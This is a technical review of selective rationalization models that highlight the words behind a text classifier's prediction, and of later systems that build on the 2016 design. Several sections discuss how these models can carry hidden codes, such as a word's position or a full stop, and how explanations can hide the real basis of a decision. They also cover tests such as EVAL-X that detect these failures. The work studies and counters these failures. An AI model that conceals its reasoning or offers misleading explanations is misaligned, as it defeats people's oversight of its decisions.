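*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* argues that codes should be rarer when the model predicts star ratings, as in the 2016 work, because the generator gets more feedback. With two labels, the generator is rewarded only for getting the predictor to choose the correct one. With ratings, it is also rewarded for selecting a word that moves the prediction from 2 stars to 3 when the true rating is 4.

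A lack of capacity can't be the reason, because the position of a single selected word could signal any rating. If ratings come in half-star steps, they have eleven possible values, and a 145-word review has 145 positions. But the two networks would have to learn eleven associations instead of two, and the generator would be rewarded from the start for selecting genuine opinion words.

More labels may help for a similar reason. In the paper's third dataset, the task is to identify which of 19 relations holds between two marked words or phrases in a sentence. Little visible degeneration was expected there, but the paper reports finding "quite a few cases". In one, the sentence says that four strains of avian influenza viruses have caused human infections, and the label is cause and effect. The 2016 design selected "viruses" and the words up to "caused" but left out "human infections". This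 rationale is incomplete, but it is poor evidence of a code, because "caused" is the word a person would point to.

The higher precision with star ratings supports the claim about feedback, so the regression argument makes codes in the original experiments less likely. It doesn't rule them out, because a code could consist of words inside the annotated sentences.

### What readers take a highlight to mean

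Jacovi and Goldberg object that a rationale can describe the model's steps correctly and still mislead its reader. They group the claims that a reader might attach to highlighted text into two readings. The highlight can be read as a summary, made before any decision and containing everything that the decision used, or as evidence that supports a decision already made. In their view, the 2016 design guarantees neither. The generator is supposed to select text before the predictor classifies it, so the highlight isn't evidence for an earlier decision. Nor is it guaranteed to be a neutral summary, because the generator may make a hidden decision before selecting the text.

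They distinguish two failures. A "Trojan explanation" carries information in a way the reader doesn't expect, such as through the position of the highlight or the number of commas in it. A "dominant selector" passes on words with their normal meaning, but chooses them for some other reason. In their invented example, a film review says "Interesting movie about the history of Iran" and then expresses disappointment that it's so short. The selector predicts a negative label because of "Iran", which correlates highly with negative reviews in the training data. But it highlights "disappointed", so the reader sees an innocent mistake instead of the objectionable reason for the prediction.

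One test of whether Trojan explanations might occur in practice was to train a second network to predict a model's decisions from the mask alone, without any words. The test compared the 2016 design with FRESH, which Jain and colleagues introduced in 2020. FRESH trains its selector before its predictor, so training doesn't reward the selector for encoding the decision in the mask.

| Dataset | Random guessing | 2016 design | FRESH |
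|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences | 50.0% | 59.7% | 52.2% |
| News topics | 25.0% | 41.4% | 35.4% |
| Full film reviews | 50.0% | 69.1% | 54.2% |
| Evidence Inference | 33.3% | 33.5% | 38.9% |
| Electronics reviews | 50.0% | 60.8% | 58.4% |

A network can use masks from the 2016 design to predict that model's decisions better than chance on four of the five datasets. Jacovi and Goldberg note that this doesn't prove that the predictor uses the signal. A mask that only marks relevant text can also predict the decision, for instance if complaints tend to come at the end of a review. The FRESH results suggest that such patterns are common. The large difference on full film reviews is harder to explain this way, and is the best sign in the table that joint training adds something. Random guessing is also a weak baseline, because a network can beat it by always predicting the model's most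 common decision.

A similar test used counts of punctuation marks and capital letters, together with the length of the selection. For the 2016 design on full film reviews, these features predicted the model's decision 57.8% of the time, compared with 51.2% when taken from the full text. Selection made them slightly more informative, but at 57.8% they can explain only a small part of the model's decisions.

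The dominant selector seems less of a problem for the 2016 design than for some later systems. In the Iran example, the selector had learned to imitate human highlights, which pushed it toward a word that people would find plausible as a rationale. Lei and colleagues' generator never trains on human highlights. If "Iran" predicts the label better than "disappointed", the generator lowers its loss most by selecting "Iran", which makes the fault visible.

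The list of claims also comes from argument and from the social-science literature on explanation, so how often readers actually hold each one is unknown. The objection still allows one modest claim, that the words are sufficient for the encoder, which gives the same output whenever it gets the same input. Readers go wrong when they assume the words are sufficient for the same reason a person would find them convincing.

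### Predicting a digit from one pixel

*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan et al., 2021) analyzes methods that train a selector and a predictor together and penalize the number of selected features. It proves that if the full input determines the class and there are at least as many input features as classes, the best solution selects at most one feature. The selector identifies the class and encodes it by selecting a feature that stands for it, and the predictor decodes the class from that choice. The paper extends the result to uncertain labels, where different combinations of selected features can stand for different probabilities.

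The main experiments use images and synthetic data. On a standard collection of handwritten digits, a method called L2X selected one pixel per image and reached 96.0% accuracy, compared with 97.8% from full images. The value of a single pixel isn't enough to distinguish ten digits, so most of the information about the digit must have come from the pixel's location.

To detect such codes, Jethani and colleagues propose a test called EVAL-X. It trains a new predictor on inputs that keep each feature with probability one half. These random masks are independent of the label, so the predictor can't learn a code from them. EVAL-X then measures the predictor's accuracy on the selections under test. L2X's accuracy fell to 11.4%, about the level of guessing. The accuracy of INVASE, which, like the 2016 design, makes independent yes-or-no selections and trains with the score-function estimator, fell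 from 93.1% to 50.3%.

They also propose a remedy, REAL-X, which trains the model's own predictor on random masks in the same way and uses only the selector's loss to choose features. Its accuracy fell from 93.8% to 86.7%. On chest X-rays, two radiologists ranked its selections first among four methods almost every time, with an average rank of 1.08.

Training the evaluator on random masks matters because a new predictor trained on the selections could also learn how they encode the label. *Don't be fooled* (2023) makes the same criticism of retrained evaluators, which can give high scores to methods that encode the label in the locations of removed features.

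EVAL-X has its own weakness when selections are short. An image in the digit collection has 784 pixels, so the coin tosses used in training keep 392 on average, with a standard deviation of 14. In a 145-word review, they would keep about 72 words, with a standard deviation of 6, and almost never as few as 10. A low score on a ten-word rationale may therefore partly reflect how rarely EVAL-X saw such short inputs in training. Jethani and colleagues compared EVAL-X with separate models trained for each subset of features and found similar results. This is reassuring, but it doesn't establish how EVAL-X would behave on ten-word rationales.

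The best defense of the 2016 design is that training may not reach the optimum the proof describes. Lei and colleagues' models selected 7% to 14% of each review, mostly from the right sentences, although a perfect code could have used one arbitrary word. Joint methods also fell short of the theory in the synthetic experiments, where one feature decides which of the others determine the label. In theory, joint methods should leave that feature out, because the predictor can infer its value from which other features were selected. REAL-X always selected it. The joint methods selected it 24% to 62% of the time, which Jethani and colleagues attribute partly to incomplete optimization.

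Beer reviews also contain features of this kind. A heading such as "s:" marks the "nice" that follows it as a comment on smell. The generator can use the heading but select only "nice", so the rationale omits a word that was essential to the choice. Although this is not a secret code, it is another way in which unselected words affect the prediction.

### Whether the generator needs an explanation too

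Zheng and colleagues use such codes to argue more generally that a rationale explains nothing unless people understand how the generator selects it. In their construction, a black-box classifier first predicts the label from the full text. A selector then encodes that label by picking either the first word or the first two, and a second classifier recovers the label from the number of words. This model can match the accuracy of the black box because the black box determines the label.

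They also claim that a comprehensiveness requirement can't exclude the code, because the selector can output all the relevant words and add its signal at the start. This doesn't seem to follow if the complement predictor's input has visible gaps, because it could then detect the signal too. Adding a full stop for one label and a comma for the other would hide the signal better, because the gaps don't directly show which mark is missing.

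Their other variant is harder to answer. After the black box has decided, the selector picks the three most positive or most negative words in the text, depending on the decision. These rationales look reasonable, but the black box may have used different evidence. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) shows that EVAL-X can miss this kind of construction. Its explanations for film reviews used only the predicted label and the statistical association between words and labels. With only ten tokens, EVAL-X's accuracy measure was 83.7%, too high for the explanations to be flagged as a code. A test on random masks catches signals that are meaningless by themselves, but it doesn't flag words that do suggest the label.

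Zheng and colleagues also tested how predictable the selections are. They trained the 2016 design on film-review sentences with five classes, then replaced one word at a time with a near-synonym, such as "slice" for "piece". People judged that 91 of 100 checked replacements left the sentiment unchanged, and that the same rationale would still be adequate for all 91. Among the replacements that didn't change the model's prediction, 22.6% changed the selection, compared with 33.5% for the differentiable mask of Bastings and colleagues.

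This is weaker evidence against the 2016 design than it first appears. Nearly all the affected selections changed by a single word, and 78.3% of the changes were at the replaced word. Selecting "slice" but not "piece" is a little arbitrary, but several rationales can each be sufficient for the same prediction. This instability makes the generator harder to understand, but it doesn't show that the generator sends the encoder a code.

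In a user study, graduate students with machine-learning knowledge first saw ten of the models' selections, then tried to match selections to the original and altered versions of 20 sentences. They got 45 of 80 right, or 56%, where guessing would give 50%. The standard error is about 5.6 points, so the result is compatible with both guessing and a modest ability to predict the selections.

Zheng and colleagues ask what is interpretable about the model if both of its networks are black boxes. The best answer is its intermediate step, the ten selected words. A person can read them, judge whether they support the label, and notice if the selection is a full stop or concerns the wrong aspect. Nobody can do this with the internal numbers of an ordinary classifier. Reading the words reveals some faults, but it can't reveal when a sensible-looking rationale hides a decision made on other grounds.

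### An attacker as a test for codes

In 2025, Liu and colleagues trained an attacker to make the predictor give the wrong label, which is a more direct test for codes in text. In the example with the two short reviews, the attacker could select "bottle" from the positive review, and the predictor would answer "negative". If the predictor relied on "lovely" and "awful" instead, the attack would fail, because neither review contains the other's adjective.

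In real reviews, the attacker can also succeed by selecting genuine opinions, so its high success rate against the 2016 design doesn't measure codes alone. Showing people the words selected in successful attacks could separate the two. If readers also guess the wrong label, the attacker has found misleading evidence, but if they can't infer any label from the words, the words are probably a code.

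Liu and colleagues also separate two questions that the original argument treats as one: whether the predictor used the rationale, and whether the rationale shows what makes a beer's appearance good or bad. A full stop may be faithful to the predictor, which did use it, but it does not show why the appearance is good or bad. They regard answering the second question as the purpose of the 2016 framework. On that view, a rationale that only encodes the label is a failure, even though the predictor's input is known exactly.

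### Making the prediction first

Jacovi and Goldberg propose reversing the two steps. A predictor first decides from the full text, a selector then looks for a few words that support the decision, and a check confirms that the predictor gives the same answer from those words alone. The selector can't influence the decision, so it can't pass the predictor a decision of its own through the words it picks. The check also enforces sufficiency as the 2016 paper defined it.

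Zheng and colleagues disagree, holding that a rationale should come before the prediction. They also object that a model trained on complete texts may respond arbitrarily to texts with most words missing. Jacovi and Goldberg partly address this problem by also training the predictor on randomly masked texts. They concede, however, that the word "nice" might pass the check and still be too trivial to help anyone understand the decision.

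In *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization*, Brinner and Zarrieß (2025) also start from a finished classifier. For each text, they adjust a mask with values between 0 and 1, replacing masked words with uninformative padding. They optimize the mask to make the visible text score high for the chosen class and the hidden text score low. Additional terms keep the mask small and its values similar for neighboring words. Their criteria are sufficiency, comprehensiveness and compactness, taken from the three-network study, but they train no generator alongside the classifier, so the classifier can't develop a code with one.

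The optimization can still exploit the classifier's quirks. Brinner and Zarrieß note that neural networks behave unpredictably on inputs unlike their training data, and that optimizing an input quickly produces such inputs, so they add random noise to make the search less sensitive to them. Even a mask that meets all three criteria shows only how the classifier responds to two altered versions of the text. The classifier based its original prediction on all the words, including any interactions between the words the mask keeps and the words it hides.

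## How later systems reused the design

Researchers have answered most objections to the 2016 design by changing one part and keeping the rest. The parts are easy to separate because the generator passes only the selected words to the encoder.

### Why the design was easy to build on

The design does not depend on the recurrent networks of 2016. Dai and Goebel use pretrained transformers, networks that process all the words of a text at once, for both the generator and the predictor. They also apply the design to images, dividing each into 196 square patches from which the generator selects. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, their largest model reached 96.4% accuracy with about 15% of the patches, compared with 98.4% for the same kind of network with the whole image.

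Because training needs only labels, the design suits fields where annotated rationales are scarce. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* uses INAS, a set of 954 titles and abstracts from invasion biology, each labeled with which of ten hypotheses it addresses. Only 750 have evidence annotations, and the training loss doesn't use them. However, the paper used annotations to choose which training epoch to keep, whereas Lei and colleagues chose by the value of the training objective. Someone with no annotations might therefore get somewhat worse rationales than the paper reports.

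The penalties depend only on the mask, so a researcher can rewrite them without touching either network. Chang and colleagues replaced the fixed cost per word with

λ₁ · |selection rate − α|

where α is the selection rate that the designer wants. *Enhancing the Rationale-Input Alignment for Self-explaining Rationalization* adopts this formula and calls it the most widely used version. Dai and Goebel instead square the difference between the number of selected words and the target number, so missing the target by ten words costs 100 times as much as missing it by one. They also leave out the contiguity penalty, and with it any pressure to select whole phrases.

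Lei and colleagues published their code and data, and the data have stayed useful for longer. Bastings and colleagues used the beer reviews to replicate the 2016 setting, and *Enhancing the Rationale-Input Alignment* still used the de-correlated subsets in 2023. The code became less useful once transformers had replaced recurrent networks. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions* compares its model with a new implementation of the 2016 design, because the original did not use transformers. For its comparison with a later system, it could reuse code that another group had adapted to BERT.

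### Replacing the sampler and the length control

Bastings and colleagues kept the two networks but replaced the yes-or-no choice for each word with a gate, which can also take values between 0 and 1. For each word, the generator outputs two positive numbers, a and b, which set the shape of a probability distribution (the Kumaraswamy distribution). The model then draws a random number u between 0 and 1 and computes the gate z:

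k = (1 − (1 − u)^(1/b))^(1/a)

t = −0.1 + 1.2k

z = min(1, max(0, t))

With a = b = 0.5, a draw of u = 0.1 gives a gate of exactly 0, u = 0.5 gives 0.575, and u = 0.9 gives exactly 1. Over many draws, about 16% of the gates are 0, 21% are 1, and the rest are in between.

At test time, the most likely option for a word's gate may be a value between 0 and 1, in which case the model multiplies the word vector by an expected value. A rationale can therefore contain partly selected words, which the 2016 design did not allow. The precision score counts any word with a non-zero gate as selected.

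The method in the same paper controls rationale length with a penalty weight, λ, that changes during training. The training objective is the prediction loss plus λ(R − r), where R is the expected selection rate and r is the target rate. Training updates the networks to lower this objective and updates λ to raise it. When the model selects too many words, R − r is positive, so λ grows and strengthens the penalty on selection. λ shrinks when the model selects too few.

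Paranjape and colleagues used another form of control, an information bottleneck, in *An Information Bottleneck Approach for Controlling Conciseness in Rationale Extraction* (2020). This training objective favors keeping information about the label while discarding other information about the input. According to *Enhancing the Rationale-Input Alignment*, their version balances predictive performance against rationale length.

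### Separate rationales for each class

The 2016 design produces one selection per text, which is awkward for a review that contains both praise and complaints. Chang and colleagues train a generator for each class, so a review gets one rationale for the positive and another for the negative label.

In one example, a beer has a positive appearance label. The positive rationale is "two inches of frothy light brown head with excellent retention", and the negative one is "really light body like water". The second phrase is a complaint about how the beer feels in the mouth, not how it looks. The generator apparently selected text about a different aspect to supply the negative sentiment.

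The system trains the positive generator with a discriminator, a network that receives selected words and estimates how likely they are to have come from a positive review. The generator selects words from both positive and negative reviews, and either way its reward increases with this estimate. Chang and colleagues call the selections from positive reviews factual and those from negative reviews counterfactual.

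Suppose the word "today" occurs in 30% of both positive and negative reviews, while "lovely" occurs in 40% of positive reviews and 5% of negative ones. If the generator selects "today" from every positive review that contains it, it can select the word just as often from negative reviews, so the discriminator can't use it to distinguish the two classes. But the generator can select "lovely" from at most 5% of negative reviews, so selecting that word gives the discriminator useful information and benefits the generator more than selecting "today" does.

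This also works against codes. If the generator always picks the last word of a positive review, it can pick the last word of a negative review too. Chang and colleagues conclude that their system does not suffer from degeneration. But their proof treats a text as an unordered collection of words that occur independently, so it doesn't show what trained networks do with real sentences.

On Amazon reviews, with about 20% of the words selected, the system's F1 for the correct label was 43.6 on books and 46.4 on electronics, compared with 29.5 and 31.3 for the 2016 design. On beer reviews, it scored higher than the 2016 design for appearance (59.9 versus 56.2) and palate (50.9 versus 47.5), but lower for smell (40.1 versus 57.3). The paper suggests that the annotated smell passages often contain mixed opinions, so a one-sided rationale can cover only part of them. The generator also sometimes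 selected words about other aspects to reach the required length.

The system gives up more of the 2016 design than these scores indicate. It finds evidence for whichever class the user names, but it doesn't predict the label. A user who wants to know why a classifier called a review positive gets the strongest evidence for "positive" and for "negative", but the classifier may not have based its decision on either.

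### When the two networks trap each other

Joint training can settle on poor rationales even without a code. *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* explains this with a text of two sentences, from which the generator selects one. The first sentence is the more informative. But suppose the generator starts by selecting the second, and the predictor learns to use only that. The paper gives example losses for the four combinations:

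| | Predictor fitted to sentence 1 | Predictor fitted to sentence 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Generator selects sentence 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Generator selects sentence 2 | 20 | 2 |

The best combination has a loss of 1, but neither network can improve on the combination with a loss of 2 by changing alone, a situation the paper calls interlocking. If the generator switches to the first sentence, the loss rises to 10, and if the predictor switches, it rises to 20.

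Randomizing the selection doesn't necessarily help. Let p be the probability of selecting sentence 1, and suppose that these two predictors are the only ones possible. The expected loss is p + 20(1 − p) with the first predictor and 10p + 2(1 − p) with the second. If training always finds the better of the two, the loss rises from 2 at p = 0 to about 7.3 at p = 2/3, then falls to 1 at p = 1, so a generator that follows the gradient from p = 0 stays there.

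The paper proves a general version of this. For any fixed predictor, the expected loss is a straight line in p. The lowest possible loss at each p is the minimum over these lines, so it is a concave function of p and can have separate local minima at the two ends.

The theorem shows that traps can occur, but they are not inevitable. A predictor with enough capacity could learn to use both sentences well. The expected loss would then be p + 2(1 − p), which falls steadily from 2 to 1 as p rises from 0 to 1. Whether this happens depends largely on whether the generator keeps selecting the first sentence often enough for the predictor to learn from it.

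The paper's remedy, A2R (attention-to-rationale), adds a second predictor that receives every sentence, weighted by the generator's selection probabilities. A sentence with a weight of 0.1 still contributes a little, so this predictor can learn to use the sentence before the generator gives it a high probability. Training lowers the error of both predictors and the gap between their outputs. After training, the system uses only the predictor that receives selected text, as in the 2016 design.

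A drawback of attention is that its loss is usually lowest when it gives some weight to both sentences, since together they contain more information. The larger weight may even go to the worse sentence. The proof that attention avoids the trap also requires fairly strong assumptions about the shape of the loss.

When the models selected one sentence per beer review, A2R raised F1 from 65.9 to 70.0 for smell and from 51.0 to 58.0 for palate, but only from 72.8 to 72.9 for appearance.

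One experiment deliberately creates interlocking by first training the predictor on only the opening sentence of each beer review, which is usually about appearance, and then training both networks on smell or palate. *Enhancing the Rationale-Input Alignment* reports that the 2016 design and A2R hardly work for palate after this pretraining. Its own method performs only slightly worse, because its frozen full-text predictor can't adapt to a bad selection.

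### Training the parts separately

Jain and colleagues abandoned joint training in 2020, mainly because they thought sampled masks give noisy gradients and make the results very sensitive to the settings. They also doubted differentiable masks, which tend to replace unselected words with zero vectors. This may harm a transformer, especially when researchers lack the resources to retrain its lower layers, as in their experiments.

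Their alternative, FRESH (Faithful Rationale Extraction from Saliency tHresholding), trains up to three models in turn:

1. A support model learns to classify full texts. Its attention weights or gradients then give each word an importance score.
2. An extractor turns the scores into a selection. It can apply a simple rule, or it can be a network that learns to reproduce the rule's selections.
3. A new classifier learns to predict the label from the extracted words alone.

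The rule selects either the k words with the highest scores or the k neighboring words with the highest total score. For example, the words in "lovely but faint smell" might have scores of 0.50, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.35. If k = 2, the first option selects "lovely" and "smell". The second selects "lovely but", because its total of 0.55 is higher than the 0.45 for "faint smell". Requiring neighboring words can therefore exclude the word that "lovely" describes.

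The importance scores don't have to explain the support model accurately, because the final classifier is a different model that receives only the extracted words. FRESH keeps this central restriction of the 2016 design without sampling masks. However, the extractor gets no feedback from the final classifier, so if it misses an essential word, the classifier's errors can't be used to correct it. The support model is also trained to classify the full text, so the choice of words may reflect its prediction from that text.

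Jain and colleagues tested FRESH on five English datasets, whose average text length ranged from 17 words for sentences from film reviews to 728 words for full film reviews. They report that FRESH predicted labels better than jointly trained models, which they rebuilt on BERT to make the comparison fair.

### Pretrained transformers

When researchers rebuilt the 2016 design on BERT, it scored an F1 of only 20.5 on beer appearance. In the same comparison, Paranjape and colleagues' bottleneck model also scored 20.5, and Guerreiro and Martins's SPECTRA scored 28.6. But the method in *Enhancing the Rationale-Input Alignment*, which uses a frozen predictor, reached 72.8 with BERT, so the problem seems to lie in the training and not in transformers as such. The frozen-predictor method selected slightly more text than the 2016 design (18.7% against 15.8%), but this can explain only a small part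 of the difference.

*Rationalizing Transformer Predictions* makes a more radical change by using a single transformer for classification and selection. The paper lists six faults of earlier designs:

- They need sampled masks.
- They give one rationale for all classes.
- Their networks can interlock.
- The generator can decide the label on the predictor's behalf.
- The rationales match human annotations poorly.
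- Classification gets worse.

It claims to be the only method that addresses all six.

The model processes the full text, predicts a label, and gives each word a mask value between 0 and 1 for every class. Training then tests the mask for the correct label the same way Brinner and Zarrieß test masks for finished classifiers. The marked words alone should lead to that label, and the remaining words should not. The same model classifies both sets of words, and the mask is trained to mark the words that matter to its own predictions, which the paper calls self-training. The extra passes over these altered texts do not train the model to classify them.

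Brinner and Zarrieß also devised the mask formula, which they first published in 2023. Each word i has a weight wᵢ and a width σᵢ, and the mask value of word j is

mⱼ = sigmoid(Σᵢ wᵢ · exp(−d(i, j)² ÷ σᵢ))

where d(i, j) is the distance between the two words and the sigmoid squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training pulls the widths toward 3. At that width, a word contributes 72% of its weight to its immediate neighbors, 26% to words two places away and 5% to words three places away.

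Suppose the four words of "lovely but faint smell" have weights of 3, −1, −1 and 3. Without influence from its neighbors, "but" would have a mask value of 0.27. With a width of 3 for every word, its value rises to 0.77, so the mask covers the whole phrase. The 2016 design uses a contiguity penalty to fill such gaps. The paper found that penalty ineffective in its transformer versions of earlier designs, because strengthening it soon made them select every word or none.

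The paper reports tests of the method on 2,000 film reviews and on the INAS abstracts. In the table below, rationale F1 measures the overlap between the words the annotators marked and an equal number of each method's highest-scoring words. Sufficiency is the drop in the correct label's probability when the model receives only the highest-scoring words, so lower is better. Comprehensiveness is the drop when those words are removed, so higher is better. Both are averages over 19 selection rates, from 5% to 95%.

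| Dataset and method | Classification F1 | Rationale F1 | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, random scores | – | 0.312 | 0.227 | 0.238 |
| Film reviews, LIME | 0.965 | 0.369 | 0.005 | 0.603 |
| Film reviews, 2016 design | 0.930 | 0.508 | −0.024 | 0.210 |
| Film reviews, A2R | 0.955 | 0.486 | 0.109 | 0.320 |
| Film reviews, self-training | 0.975 | 0.544 | −0.029 | 0.851 |
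| INAS, random scores | – | 0.222 | 0.194 | 0.191 |
| INAS, LIME | 0.776 | 0.273 | 0.097 | 0.406 |
| INAS, 2016 design | 0.753 | 0.270 | −0.052 | 0.367 |
| INAS, A2R | 0.654 | 0.264 | 0.128 | 0.338 |
| INAS, self-training | 0.777 | 0.416 | 0.088 | 0.697 |

The 2016 design does surprisingly well on film reviews, where its rationales match the annotations better than A2R's or LIME's do. A film review has one overall verdict, so almost any opinion in it is relevant. On the INAS abstracts, the 2016 design is only slightly better than random. These abstracts can address several hypotheses, so a single rationale can't separate the evidence for each. The self-training method, which has a mask for every class, gains most on this dataset.

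On INAS, the 2016 design does better than self-training on sufficiency, which makes sense because its predictor trains on selected words. Self-training does much better on comprehensiveness, but its training loss rewards something very close to that measure. The classification scores are less informative, since the paper attributes self-training's small lead over an ordinary classifier to variation between training runs.

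Another comparison in the paper supports keeping a network that learns to select words. Brinner and Zarrieß's method reached a rationale F1 of 0.423 when it optimized a separate mask for each film review. A network trained to reproduce those masks reached 0.534. According to the paper, the accidental features of a mask differ from text to text, so a network trained on many texts mostly learns what the masks have in common.

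The self-training method's classifier trains on unaltered text, so it can't develop a code with a generator or become trapped by poor selections. But because it also predicts from the full text, the method loses the guarantee that made the 2016 design attractive, which was that the prediction depends only on the rationale. The rationale is instead a second output, trained to agree with the prediction. This makes it closer to an explanation of a finished classifier than to a rationale in the 2016 sense.

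### Learning rationales from a larger model

Dai and Goebel (whose paper appeared in January 2026) keep both networks and the restriction on the predictor's input. They noticed that small models lose more accuracy than large ones when they have to select words, and they address this with distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to imitate a large "teacher". Here the teacher is itself a generator-predictor model. The student's loss is

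0.3 · (its own loss) + 0.7 · (its difference from the teacher)

The second term compares the two models' predictions and their selection probabilities for each word. Since the models exchange only selections and predictions, their internal layers don't have to match.

The text experiment used IMDB, a collection of 50,000 film reviews with positive or negative labels. The models received up to 256 tokens (words or pieces of words) per review and selected about 10% of them. The accuracies are averages over ten runs:

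| Model | Full text | Selected words | Selected words, with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT Base (teacher) | 91.4% | 91.2% | – |
| BERT Small | 88.9% | 88.1% | 90.6% |
| BERT Mini | 87.7% | 86.3% | 89.2% |

Both student models did better with a teacher and a tenth of the text than with the full text alone. Dai and Goebel suggest that the teacher's rationales contain predictive patterns the students had missed. The comparison can't show this, because the full-text students had no teacher, and distillation might have improved them just as much.

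In experiments on CIFAR-10, a small image model reached 88.9% accuracy without a teacher and 96.8% with one. Learning only the teacher's selections gave 96.7%, while learning only its predictions gave 70.2%, worse than having no teacher. With a teacher the same size as the student, accuracy was 91.1%. Most of the gain therefore came from learning a better model's choice of patches, which fits the view that selection is the hard part of joint training.

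Removing the student's own loss left a fully supervised method, which Dai and Goebel compare to FRESH. Accuracy fell by only 0.1 points for the small model and 0.8 for the smallest. Feedback between the networks seems to add little when a good teacher model already provides the patch selections.

Dai and Goebel measured accuracy but not agreement with human annotations, because a rationale may correctly show what a model relied on even if no doctor would highlight it. For example, a model might predict cancer from the name of a hospital. But high accuracy doesn't show whether the selected input is evidence for the label or a code for it. A code based on location is possible in the image experiments, because the predictor also receives the position of each selected patch. Dai and Goebel acknowledge the danger of such hidden channels and argue that the teacher limits the student's freedom to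 develop one. However, the student will learn any code the teacher uses, so their argument depends on checking the teacher first.

Neither of these transformer papers compares its rationales with words selected by a large language model. In 2023, *Enhancing the Rationale-Input Alignment* cited research that found such models poor at extractive tasks, but that research is too old to provide much evidence about current models.

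### What each system kept and changed

| System | Kept from 2016 | Changed |
|---|---|---|
| Bastings and colleagues | Joint training of two networks | Differentiable gates and a target selection rate |
| *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* | Generator and predictor | A third network that predicts from the unselected words |
| Chang and colleagues | Short selections learned from labels | A rationale for each class, with discriminators in place of the predictor |
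| Paranjape and colleagues | Generator and predictor | A bottleneck objective to control length |
| Jain and colleagues | Prediction from the selected words alone | Separate training, without sampled masks |
| *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics* | Prediction from the selected words alone | A second predictor with attention during training |
| *Enhancing the Rationale-Input Alignment* | Joint training of two networks | A frozen full-text predictor that also judges the selection |
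| *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions* | Rationales learned from labels | One network, prediction from the full text and a mask for each class |
| Dai and Goebel | Joint training and prediction from the selection alone | Guidance from a larger model and no contiguity penalty |
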